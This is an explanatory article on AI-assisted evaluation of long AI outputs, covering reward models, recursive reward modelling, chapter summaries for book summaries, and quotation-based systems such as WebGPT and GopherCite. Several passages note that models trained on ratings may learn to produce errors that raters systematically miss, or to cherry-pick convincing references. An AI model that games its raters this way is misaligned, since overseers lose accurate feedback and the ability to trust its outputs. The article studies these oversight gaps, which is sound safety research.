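# Using AI Assistants to Help People Evaluate Long AI Outputs

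## Why people need help to judge long AI outputs

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges an AI model's output with help from a second model. The output might be a summary of a novel, a research report with hundreds of claims or a large program. The person is called the rater, the model that wrote the output is the answering model, and the model that helps the rater is the assistant. The assistant can be a separate model or another copy of the answering model. It might give the rater a shorter version of the source, a quotation or a list of suspected mistakes. Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them, so if raters regularly overlook a mistake, the model can learn to make it regularly.

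### How ratings train a model

An early version of the method for language models appears in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, from 2020, where the task was to summarize short online posts. A rater reads two summaries of the same post and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score, r. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater would choose one summary over the other:

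$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two summaries with equal scores have an even predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring summary about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. The answering model then writes new summaries, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the answering model more likely to write summaries that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps its writing close to how it wrote before.

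OpenAI ran a million rounds of this last step, and raters did not have to read those million summaries because the reward model scored them instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) counts this among the main advantages of the approach, since reinforcement learning often needs far more feedback than people can practically give. But the reward model also spreads rating errors. Collecting more ratings will mostly cancel out random errors, but if raters keep missing the same kind of mistake, the reward model gives high scores to outputs that contain it, and training produces more of them. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) warns that models may learn to write things that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice.

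People also use ratings to test finished models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had raters score summaries of whole books from 1 to 7, with separate ratings for accuracy, coverage of the source and coherence. A wrong rating in such a test misleads the people who decide whether the model is good enough, though it doesn't change the model itself.

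### Where unaided judgment fails

A rater judging a summary of a short post can read the post in about a minute. Judging a summary of a book directly means reading the book, which takes many hours, as OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) points out. Wu and colleagues trained on books that averaged over 100,000 words, and estimated that having raters read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per data point as their own method. AI outputs have also grown longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests AI judges on outputs that average more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while earlier benchmarks of this kind typically averaged under 500.

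Extra time does not help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), ordinary paid raters label simple images well but cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. Experts are scarce and are a recurring expense. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executive decisions, has 413 questions but an expert's ideal answer for only 33 of them. Its organizers cannot easily add newer models once they lose access to their experts.

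Experts also disagree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written plans for a lung cancer study. On average, two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by more than the ratings of the two kinds of system being compared. Poor rater training, a bad rating form, or plans of similar quality might explain part of this.

The best measurement of how accurately ordinary raters judge AI outputs comes from a much smaller task than judging a report. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web but had no assistant. Their verdicts matched the reference labels (the verdicts the researchers treated as correct) 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority vote of several raters raised this to 80.6%.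 If a rater checked a ten-sentence answer with 75.1% accuracy per sentence, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 6%. Real mistakes are surely not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how errors accumulate over a long text. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences partly because good reference labels are harder to collect for a whole response, which also makes it hard to measure how badly people judge long outputs.

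Developers can replace human raters with automatic checks or AI judges on some tasks. Automatic checks work where a program can test the answer, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that they capture less of what matters as tasks grow broader, and that many tasks are described too vaguely for anything except human verification. AI judges do better than an average rater on some narrow tasks, as the fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues does. But on questions that call for expert judgment, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* found that an uncalibrated frontier model agreed far less with the experts' consensus, and rewriting its instructions did not close the gap. Someone also has to check that the AI judge is right, which is again the problem of evaluating AI output.

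The general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help is called scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest just covering many outputs.

### A summary of a play the rater has not read

A rater might have to judge a 116-word summary of *Romeo and Juliet* without having read or seen the play. OpenAI's book-summarizing model produced a summary of that length from the play's 25,433 words, according to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*. Reading the summary takes half a minute, while performing the play takes two hours, according to the opening Chorus in Folger Shakespeare Library's *Romeo and Juliet*.

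To check accuracy, the rater has to split the summary into claims and compare each with the play. Some claims, such as that Romeo kills Juliet's cousin Tybalt, can be checked against a single scene. A claim that Juliet drinks poison to escape marrying Count Paris is harder to check. She does drink something to avoid the marriage, but it is the friar's potion, which only makes her appear dead. A rater who turned straight to the scene where she drinks it could easily miss this. A claim that Romeo dies without learning that Juliet is alive is harder still to check. No single passage shows that he never found out, so the rater would have to read every scene from when she drinks the potion to his death.

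Checking completeness is different because the rater is looking for things absent from the summary. Romeo begins the play in love with another woman, Rosaline. The synopsis that the Folger Shakespeare Library prints above the play leaves her out, which seems reasonable in so short a text. Leaving out Romeo and Juliet's secret marriage would be a serious fault. A rater who has not read the play cannot tell the harmless omission from the serious one, since neither Rosaline nor the wedding would appear in the summary. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge how good a summary was for its length, so the rater also has to decide whether the play contains something that deserved the space more.

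### The case for an assistant

The argument for giving this rater an assistant runs as follows:

1. Training on ratings is only as good as the ratings.
2. Unaided ratings of long outputs are often wrong.
3. Judging a piece of help is easier than judging the whole output.
4. So people with help can reliably judge outputs that they could not judge alone, and developers can train on those judgments.

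Training depends on ratings because the reward model learns from them, although random rating errors can cancel out. The evidence on time, expertise and single sentences supports the claim that raters need help, and they will probably need more of it in the future. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who was leading this line of work at OpenAI, argued that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models attempt, while people's ability to evaluate the results reliably stays the same.

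The third premise is that help is easier to judge than the whole output. The argument depends mostly on this premise, and experiments with assisted raters in effect test it. Leike gives the example of a program with hidden bugs. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a line and names an input on which that line goes wrong, a programmer can check the claim fairly quickly.

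In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike argues more broadly that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. One example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers. Leike also gives exceptions. For instance, anyone can sign their own name, but telling a real signature from a forgery takes skill. Outputs designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

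Even if the principle holds, it does not establish the third premise. Reviewing a paper may be easier than writing it but still too hard for the reviewer. The premise requires the assistant's contribution to be easier to judge than the output itself. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike argues that the assistant has an easier job than the answering model, which makes the assistant easier to evaluate. This is plausible for a single bug report but much less clear for a whole set of reports, because a rater can confirm every bug on the list and learn nothing about the bugs the assistant missed. Leike concedes this in the 2023 talk.

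### Recursive reward modelling and OpenAI's plan

A 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues developed the idea into a specific method, recursive reward modelling. Developers first train a model, A₁, on a task that people can judge directly. A₁ then helps people judge the outputs of a more capable model, A₂, during A₂'s training. A₂ in turn helps them judge A₃'s outputs, and so on. The paper's main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel in full would be slow and expensive, so assistants summarize the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each job covers one aspect of the book and involves far less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it.

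Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to statements in logic. Ordinary rating-based training resembles the search for an x that makes φ(x) true, where x is an output and φ is the rater's approval. With an assistant the statement becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

For the play, x could be the summary and y any objection to it. The summary is good if the rater still approves of it no matter which objection is raised. A real assistant offers only a few objections, so the comparison holds only to the extent that the assistant finds the important ones.

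Leike and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the assistants' tasks must together cover every aspect of quality, because training can push any unchecked aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant looked at character development, the novels could get worse in that respect without losing any reward. Second, errors might accumulate, with small mistakes by A₁ leading to larger ones in A₂. They left this second problem as an open question.

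Four years later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) named recursive reward modelling as the basis of the company's main direction. It acknowledged that training on human feedback assumes people can evaluate the work accurately. It gave three examples of existing work: chapter summaries to help raters judge a summary of a book, a web-browsing model that supplied quotes and links so that raters could check facts, and a model that wrote critical comments on its own outputs. It also warned that an assistant could amplify even subtle biases or inconsistencies of its own.

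### Four kinds of help

OpenAI's examples cover condensed text, evidence and critique. A fourth kind of help, the verdict, is common in practice. These four kinds leave the rater with very different amounts to check.

Condensed text, a shorter version of the source, is the most natural aid for judging whether a summary is complete, provided that the condensed text is faithful to the source. To summarize *Romeo and Juliet* in 116 words, OpenAI's model first wrote 72 summaries of sections of the play, totaling 5,809 words, and then seven summaries of those summaries, totaling 692 words. A rater can read the 692 words in about three minutes and see whether the final summary left out something major, such as the secret marriage.

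Evidence is a passage or page that the assistant shows because it bears on a claim. For the sentence about Juliet drinking poison, an assistant might show the moment in Act 4 when the Nurse opens the bed curtains and cries, in the text of the Folger Shakespeare Library, "Help, help! My lady's dead." The quotation is genuine and easy to verify. (The Nurse is also mistaken.)

A critique is a written statement of a particular flaw. Here it might read, "The summary has Juliet drinking poison, but the friar's potion only makes her appear dead." The rater then knows what to look for and can confirm the error by finding the scene where the friar explains the potion.

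A verdict is the assistant's own judgment of a claim or of the whole output, for example "inaccurate, 80% confident". Jain and colleagues built an assistant that could give a verdict along with quotations and its reasoning, and they varied which of these raters saw. Verdicts save the most work, but they fit the argument for assistance least well, because a verdict alone gives the rater nothing smaller to check. The rater can check it directly only by judging the summary, which is the task they needed help with. Otherwise, they have to rely on how often the assistant has been right before.

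## Chapter summaries as an aid to judging a book summary

The first large trial of condensed text was in 2021, when Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize novels, mostly using ratings from people who had not read them. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of text, so neither the model nor the raters worked with a whole book at once. Newer models can take in a whole novel, which makes the study partly dated. But raters who haven't read the book still face the same difficulties, because these come from judging a text through summaries of its source.

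### Dividing the book

The general technique, task decomposition, replaces a task that is too big to judge with smaller tasks whose answers help with the big one. For books it works like this:

1. A program cuts the book into sections of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks.
2. The model summarizes each section. It also gets as many summaries of earlier sections as will fit, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
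3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into one text, and the model summarizes that text.
4. The joining and summarizing continue until a single summary remains.

An average book yields about 200 sections. OpenAI calls the lower-level results "chapter summaries", although most sections are much shorter than a chapter. *Romeo and Juliet* takes three rounds of summarizing in all, and the word counts reported by Dynamically Typed work out as follows:

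| Round | The model reads | The model writes | Average input per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the play, 25,433 words | 72 summaries, 5,809 words | 353 words |
| 2 | 72 summaries, 5,809 words | 7 summaries, 692 words | 830 words |
| 3 | 7 summaries, 692 words | 1 summary, 116 words | 692 words |

Wu and colleagues told raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had summarized at that step. In round 1, that text is a passage of the play. For the final 116-word summary, it is the seven summaries from round 2, and the rater does not look at the play. As in OpenAI's earlier work on short posts, the researchers trained a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of summaries. The same model wrote the summaries in every round, so a rating in one round could improve its work in the others.

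This made ratings much faster. At any level above the first, a rater needed 10 to 15 minutes to read the input and make three comparisons. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and summarizing it took over an hour more. Thirteen hours is 52 to 78 times as long as 10 to 15 minutes, which fits the 50-fold time saving that Wu and colleagues estimated. They also estimated that the time needed for 100,000 ratings and sample summaries would have covered at most 2,000 books.

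A data point from somebody who knows the book isn't equivalent to one about a single step out of 200 or more, though. If raters checked every step behind the summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, they would read 31,934 words, about a quarter more than the play itself. The method saves time because raters check only a sample of the steps, and at each step they trust the lower-level summaries without checking them.

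### The test on 40 books

To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had people read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's on the 1-to-7 scale. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model-written summaries was better.

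The best model's summaries scored well below human-written ones on average, but over 5% scored 6, roughly the average OpenAI gives for human-written summaries, and over 15% scored 5. The most common and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and credited one person's actions to another. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

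Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step of the process. Wu and colleagues expected this, since the score for a whole book reflects the errors from every level below. A developer who saw only the ratings for individual steps would therefore have thought the model much better at summarizing books than its readers did.

### Faithful to the summaries, false to the book

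A book summary can match the chapter summaries and still misrepresent the book. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance with her. The model, working from the passage alone, wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. A rater checking the next level of summary against this one would find a marriage proposal and have no reason to doubt it. The rater might even mark down a book summary that correctly leaves out the proposal, because it would look incomplete.

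The summary of *Romeo and Juliet* contains a worse error. In OpenAI's 116-word version, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play, he believes she is already dead and buys the poison to kill himself in her tomb, as MyShakespeare's *Act 5, Scene 1* explains. The error may have come from the end of that scene, where Romeo tells the poison to "go with me / To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." Out of context, it is unclear who will drink the poison.

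Whether a rater could catch this error depends on where it arose. If the seven second-round summaries had Romeo planning his own death, the rater would see the contradiction within a couple of minutes. If one of them already had him planning to kill Juliet, the final summary matched its input, and a rater following the instructions should have marked it accurate, though the rater might still have doubted a plan to poison someone already in her grave. The model made this mistake about one of the best-known plots in English, even though it had seen the play before. OpenAI notes that its public samples came from works in GPT-3's training data.

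Errors also entered in the first round. Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* reproduces the model's summary of part of the balcony scene, in which Juliet asks whether her visitor is Romeo and a Montague, and "Romeo says that he is neither." In the play, he answers that he is neither if she dislikes either name, so he is offering to give up his name rather than denying it. A rater with the passage at hand could spot this error quickly, but a rater one level up, working only from the summary, would be led to believe that the visitor is not Romeo.

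Raters have even less chance of noticing what the chapter summaries leave out. Wu and colleagues worried about mysteries, where the model may leave out an early detail as trivial because its importance becomes clear only at the end. They also worried about themes that build slowly. Many small signs of love or resentment can add up to a novel's main subject, even though each is too minor to include in its chapter's summary.

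Wu and colleagues had considered having raters judge each summary against the part of the book it covered. The chapter summaries would then have been only an aid to save reading, and raters could have consulted the original when something looked contradictory or confusing. The researchers found this appealing and thought it might reduce the build-up of errors, especially if the model could also answer questions. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text, and because it would have complicated their software and made the raters' task somewhat harder. In the version they ran, the chapter summaries replaced the book as the standard of accuracy.

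### What survives three rounds

An invented calculation shows how quickly details can disappear. Suppose that an important detail has an 80% chance of getting through each round, provided that it got through the one before. Its chance of reaching the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

so the final summary lacks it 48.8% of the time. A rater holding the seven second-round summaries can notice the omission only if the detail is in one of them, which means that the last round dropped it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. In the other 36% of cases the detail vanished earlier, and nothing in front of the rater shows that it ever existed. So about three-quarters of the omissions are invisible. Raising the chance per round to 90% brings the detail into the final summary 73% of the time, but about 70% of the remaining omissions are still invisible.

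The calculation treats every detail as if it appeared once, which is too pessimistic for major events. Romeo and Juliet's secret marriage matters in many scenes, so one poor section summary would not remove it. The friar's letter to Romeo, which never arrives, is more at risk because it gets little more than one short scene and a mention near the end. Yet the ending makes no sense without it.

Wu and colleagues took 100 questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts, and looked for the answers in their model's final summaries. They judged that 10 questions could be answered correctly from the summaries, and that another 12 could be partly answered or correctly inferred. These numbers probably understate the quality of the summaries, because many of the questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied, and a good short summary omits most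 details.

They then included the question in the model's instructions at every step, asking it to answer the question or else summarize whatever was relevant. This raised the number of correctly answerable questions from 10 to 29. An assistant that is told what the rater wants to check can apparently preserve much more of the relevant information. The drawback was that the model had to go through the whole book again for each question.

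### The missing comparison

Wu and colleagues showed that people can rate the summarization steps quickly, and that training on their ratings improves the model. Readers of the 40 books scored summaries from the largest model trained this way significantly higher than those from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. But the study did not establish that chapter summaries make people more accurate at judging a book summary. It did not compare raters with and without chapter summaries on the same book summaries, or check whether raters who saw only chapter summaries gave the same verdicts as people who had read the book.

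Even that improvement provides little evidence about how well raters can judge from condensed text. One version of the model was trained only on the opening of each book, using ratings of the first 10 to 13 section summaries and of the one summary that combined them. Raters had the book's own text when judging the section summaries and relied on model-written summaries only for the combined one. This version did about as well on whole books as versions trained on every level. The many additional ratings that depended on condensed text therefore brought no measurable gain, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

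Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a software bug. One possible reason they list for the disappointing results is directly relevant to assisted evaluation. Raters agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent, so poor input summaries probably made the ratings worse too.

The missing comparison would be expensive to run because someone has to read the books to supply reference labels. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) cites a cost of $200 to $250 and 10 hours of work per book for people to check a set of summaries claim by claim, not counting the time they spent reading the book.

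Smaller studies of other tasks had mixed results. *Towards Personalized and Human-in-the-Loop Document Summarization* (2021) had 10 paid workers answer questions using either summaries or the full text. The full text took them longer but helped them answer correctly. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) tested whether summaries of source documents helped people answer yes-or-no questions about political claims. People could answer more questions with one set of summaries than with another, apparently because the model had made up helpful-looking information that wasn't in the documents. Counting only the questions answered would have made the less truthful summaries look more useful.

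More recent work looks at people checking AI agents, whose logs can be as tiring to read as a long book. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions. Summarizing groups of steps shortened the lists but could hide errors. The researchers then designed an interface that led people from a high-level outline to the detailed steps. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews this research, the interface increased participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

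*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports the most favorable result. Participants answered questions about an agent's work faster and more accurately with a structured visual display than with the raw log (95% against 76% accuracy). The questions covered what the agent had done and where it had gone wrong, so the result shows that reorganizing a long record can help people understand it, but judging whether a summary is true and complete is harder. Together, the studies suggest that condensed text works better as a guide to the source than as a substitute for it, although none of them tested this with book summaries.

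### What the method was for

In an online discussion of the book-summarizing paper, one reader said they had taken the project for ordinary capabilities research because it got a model with a very short memory to handle whole books. A member of the team replied that it was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, where people supervise models with the help of other models. The method appealed for that purpose because the amount of human data needed does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. If each round shrinks the text eightfold, a book eight times as long needs one more round, and the rater at each step still reads only a few hundred words.

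The reply conceded that training a model on whole books directly would produce better summaries, and that the team should probably have gone straight to more sophisticated ways of dividing the task. For example, if a character in chapter 2 is missing from the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to ask who this is and get an answer from a model that has read chapter 1. Without better methods such as this, developers would have to judge very large tasks by whatever outcome is easy to measure. They might run a plan to see whether it scores well, when they would rather know beforehand whether it is good.

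The same reply recommended practicing oversight on the longest texts a model can handle. By that standard, the 2021 set-up is far out of date.

### Models that read the whole book

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that accept about a million tokens, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 25 classics. The longest, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, has nearly half a million words and fit into a single prompt. The models summarized each book from its full text and also from memory, when given only the title and author. AI judges decided which kind of summary was more complete, across 25 pairings per book.

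Summaries based on the full text usually won, often by 20 points or more out of 25. But for *Hamlet* and the *Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory won by 19 to 25 points. Some of its full-text summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete, so a model can accept a whole book and still summarize it poorly. The test measured completeness, not accuracy, so a longer summary with invented events could have won.

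The model's memory also complicates the rater's job. A summary of a play as famous as *Romeo and Juliet* may draw partly on what the model learned in training, including from adaptations, so a statement in it may not come from the supplied text. Raters saw this in 2021, when the model summarized a prequel to *The Hunger Games* and added characters who appear only in the main trilogy.

Developers still sometimes summarize in stages, as *BookAsSumQA* (2025) does for books that exceed a model's limit and *SPD-RAG* (2026) does to combine findings from many documents. Ou and Lapata found that repeated merging can amplify a model's hallucinations, so they tried placing source passages next to the summaries at each merge. In their check of one novel, 72.7% of the claims were correct with this method, compared with 59.1% for merging summaries alone and 60.0% for a single reading of the text. When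 passages replaced the summaries, only 48.8% were correct, and the results tended to dwell on minor dialogue and description. One novel is a very small sample, but automatic comparisons with expert-written summaries of 194 novels were consistent with these results. It seems plausible that raters would also do best with both, using the summaries for an overview and the passages for checking.

A model that reads the whole book can also check the summary. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this with 600 summaries of fiction passages between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries contain false statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the longest passages, the best model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, reached 83%. GPT-5.2-chat fell from 78.5% on the shortest passages to 74% on the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures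 probably understate what an assistant can now do.

*LongNovel* also tests a form of task decomposition in which the model compares each small piece of a summary with the matching part of the novel and rejects the summary if any piece fails. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2-chat's accuracy from 81% to 83% but lowered that of the weaker DeepSeek-v3 from 68% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The likely reason is that more pieces give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a true summary has 20 pieces and the model judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently, the summary passes 67% of the time. At 95% per piece, it passes only 36% of the time. Decomposition therefore helps only if the model makes very few mistakes on the pieces.

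In the 2021 method, chapter summaries were the answering model's input, so raters who compared the final summary with them were checking a real step in its work. A model that reads the whole play has no such step, so an assistant has to write the chapter summaries separately. If the final summary says Romeo buys poison for Juliet and the assistant's summary of Act 5 says he buys it for himself, the rater can't tell from this which is wrong, but does know which scene to check. Agreement between the two summaries is weaker evidence if both came from copies of the same model, because the copies may misread the same line in the same way.

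An assistant that has read the whole book could also help with mysteries, because it can keep the early details that turn out to matter in its summaries. None of these studies measured whether such summaries make raters more accurate. Research on AI judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search had a similar gap. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) points out that nearly all earlier work had given those judges the full document, so it was unclear how reliable they would be with only a summary.

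## How an assistant finds and presents quotations and links

A chapter summary can tell a rater which scene to check, but settling a claim usually takes the play's own words. An assistant can find them for the rater. Systems that do this differ in detail, but the full procedure runs as follows:

1. The assistant splits the output into claims small enough to be true or false on their own.
2. It searches the source, or the web, for passages that bear on each claim.
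3. It selects a short quotation from the best passage.
4. A program confirms that the quotation appears word for word in the source.
5. The program links the quotation to its place, so that the rater can read the lines around it.
6. The rater decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

### One true claim and one false one

Suppose a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* contains the sentence "Romeo offers to give up his name for Juliet and later buys poison to kill her." The first half is true, but the second repeats the error in OpenAI's 116-word summary. The assistant splits the sentence at "and". It then splits the second half again because Romeo does buy poison, but not to kill Juliet. It also replaces "her" with "Juliet" so that each claim makes sense on its own.

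A search for the summary's own words could easily miss the best line for the claim about the name. Romeo's reply to Juliet, "Call me but love, and I'll be new baptized", doesn't contain the word "name", so the assistant has to search by meaning. The program finds the line in Act 2, Scene 2. The rater follows the link, sees that Juliet has just asked Romeo to give up his name, and accepts the claim.

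An assistant checking the claim that Romeo means to kill Juliet could search for "poison" and "Juliet" and find the ambiguous line about using the poison at Juliet's grave. The line is genuine, so it passes the program's check, but it doesn't settle the claim. In the same scene, Romeo's servant tells him that Juliet is dead, and Romeo then asks for a poison so strong that "the life-weary taker may fall dead." These two passages are much more useful, because a rater who has never read the play can reject the claim from them in about a minute. All three quotations are verbatim, so the rater's verdict depends on which ones the assistant selects.

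The program can also find the right words in the wrong place. Juliet repeats "Romeo is banished" in one speech, so those three words don't identify a single line. The problem is worse for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks the figures in papers written by AI research agents against the agents' own records. These records hold thousands of results, many of which have the same value but measure different quantities, so working out which result a claim refers to is harder than judging whether that result supports it.

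### How finely to split

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters agree more when they judge smaller claims, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters either scored a whole summary for accuracy or marked each clause as accurate or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. When raters marked clauses, the typical spread between them (the standard deviation) on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles.

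Part of this improvement probably comes from averaging many yes-or-no marks, which cancels out some random disagreement. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. And raters who agree can still all be wrong. But marking clauses shows where the error is.

Marking every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would happen if raters marked a random half. The summaries ranked similarly for accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. Marking half is good enough for comparing systems that make many mistakes, but it is less suitable for judging one good summary, because a rater who checks half the clauses has a 50% chance of missing a single false one.

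Splitting an output into claims can also lose the connections between them. In *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, one rater commented that most of a summary's claims were true, but that the summary followed the plot poorly and wouldn't make sense to someone who hadn't read the book. A summary of *Romeo and Juliet* could report every death correctly but in the wrong order. To catch this, the assistant would have to add claims about order and cause, such as "Juliet wakes after Romeo has died."

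### WebGPT

The best-known early system built on quotations is WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a typical answer was a paragraph long.

The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, its past actions and part of the current page, and it replied with one command. The commands let it run a Bing search, follow a link, find words on the page, scroll, go back or quote. When the model issued a quote command, a program looked for the words on the current page, ignoring capitals and spacing. If it found them, it saved the extract with the page's title and web domain. The model therefore could not save a made-up quotation. The model browsed until it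 chose to stop or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotations. It then wrote an answer from the saved quotations, with numbered references. Nakano and colleagues report that the false statements in its answers were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information.

GPT-3 could not use the browser at first, so people gave it about 6,200 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Raters then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each. The researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model and kept the rest for testing. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

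The raters did not have to do any research. They were instructed to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well they supported each claim, and then say which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, though, raters had to mark individual claims in only a tenth of the comparisons, and training used only the overall preference. So a rater could have chosen an answer without checking its quotations closely.

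Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. In a separate test, with WebGPT's references removed, they preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

### The case for references

Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for making a model collect references:

- Feedback becomes more accurate, because judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true.
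- Feedback becomes less noisy, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so raters agree more often.
- The system becomes more transparent, because people can inspect everything the model did in the browser, and users can follow up the sources themselves.

Transparency follows from the design. The other two reasons are plausible, but the study did not test them, because it never compared raters' accuracy with and without references. Raters with references agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, but the study has no equivalent figures for raters without them. The Reddit comparison removed the references, but it also used new raters, shorter instructions and different competing answers, so it can't isolate the effect of references.

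The 56% result measures what raters preferred when they could see the references, so it can't show that references made ratings more accurate either. Persuasive but misleading references would also raise it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing.

### GopherCite and the choice of quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. It writes an answer followed by one quotation from a page that a Google search returned. WebGPT's program checked each quotation after the model had written it, but GopherCite's software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page while the model writes a quotation. Without this restriction, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly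 only about 75% of the time after its initial training.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, meaning that the quotation alone convinced them the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers met both criteria on 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google and on 67% of 121 "Explain Like I'm Five" questions. These figures rose to about 90% and 80% when GopherCite could decline the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest reward-model scores.

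The study also gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of quotation matters. The researchers took the reference answers to the Google questions and paired them with evidence chosen in different ways:

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
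| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the evidence. The raters' task was to judge support, so they were not necessarily making mistakes. But a rater who treated "unsupported" as "false" would have rejected many correct answers because of a poor search.

Some claims can't be settled by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to settle. The claim that Romeo dies without learning that Juliet is alive is hard to settle for the same reason. An assistant could report that it searched every scene from Juliet drinking the potion to Romeo's death and found none in which he learns the truth, but the rater would have to trust the search or repeat it.

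### Who looks for the evidence

WebGPT and GopherCite cite their own sources. A separate assistant can instead look for evidence about claims somebody else wrote, as Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant does. *Peerify* (2026) applies this to scientific peer review, checking reviewers' claims against the manuscript and returning each verdict with the passages given to the checking model.

An answering model that cites its own sources can show the rater what it read, but it may not show why it gave its answer. GopherCite writes the answer before the quotation, so the quotation may be a justification found afterwards. Menick and colleagues say their method does not rule this out. WebGPT is better in this respect because it gathers its quotations before it answers, but its list of references leaves out the pages it read and did not quote. A rater would have to search the browsing record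 for those. In both systems, the evidence comes from a model trained to produce answers that people approve of.

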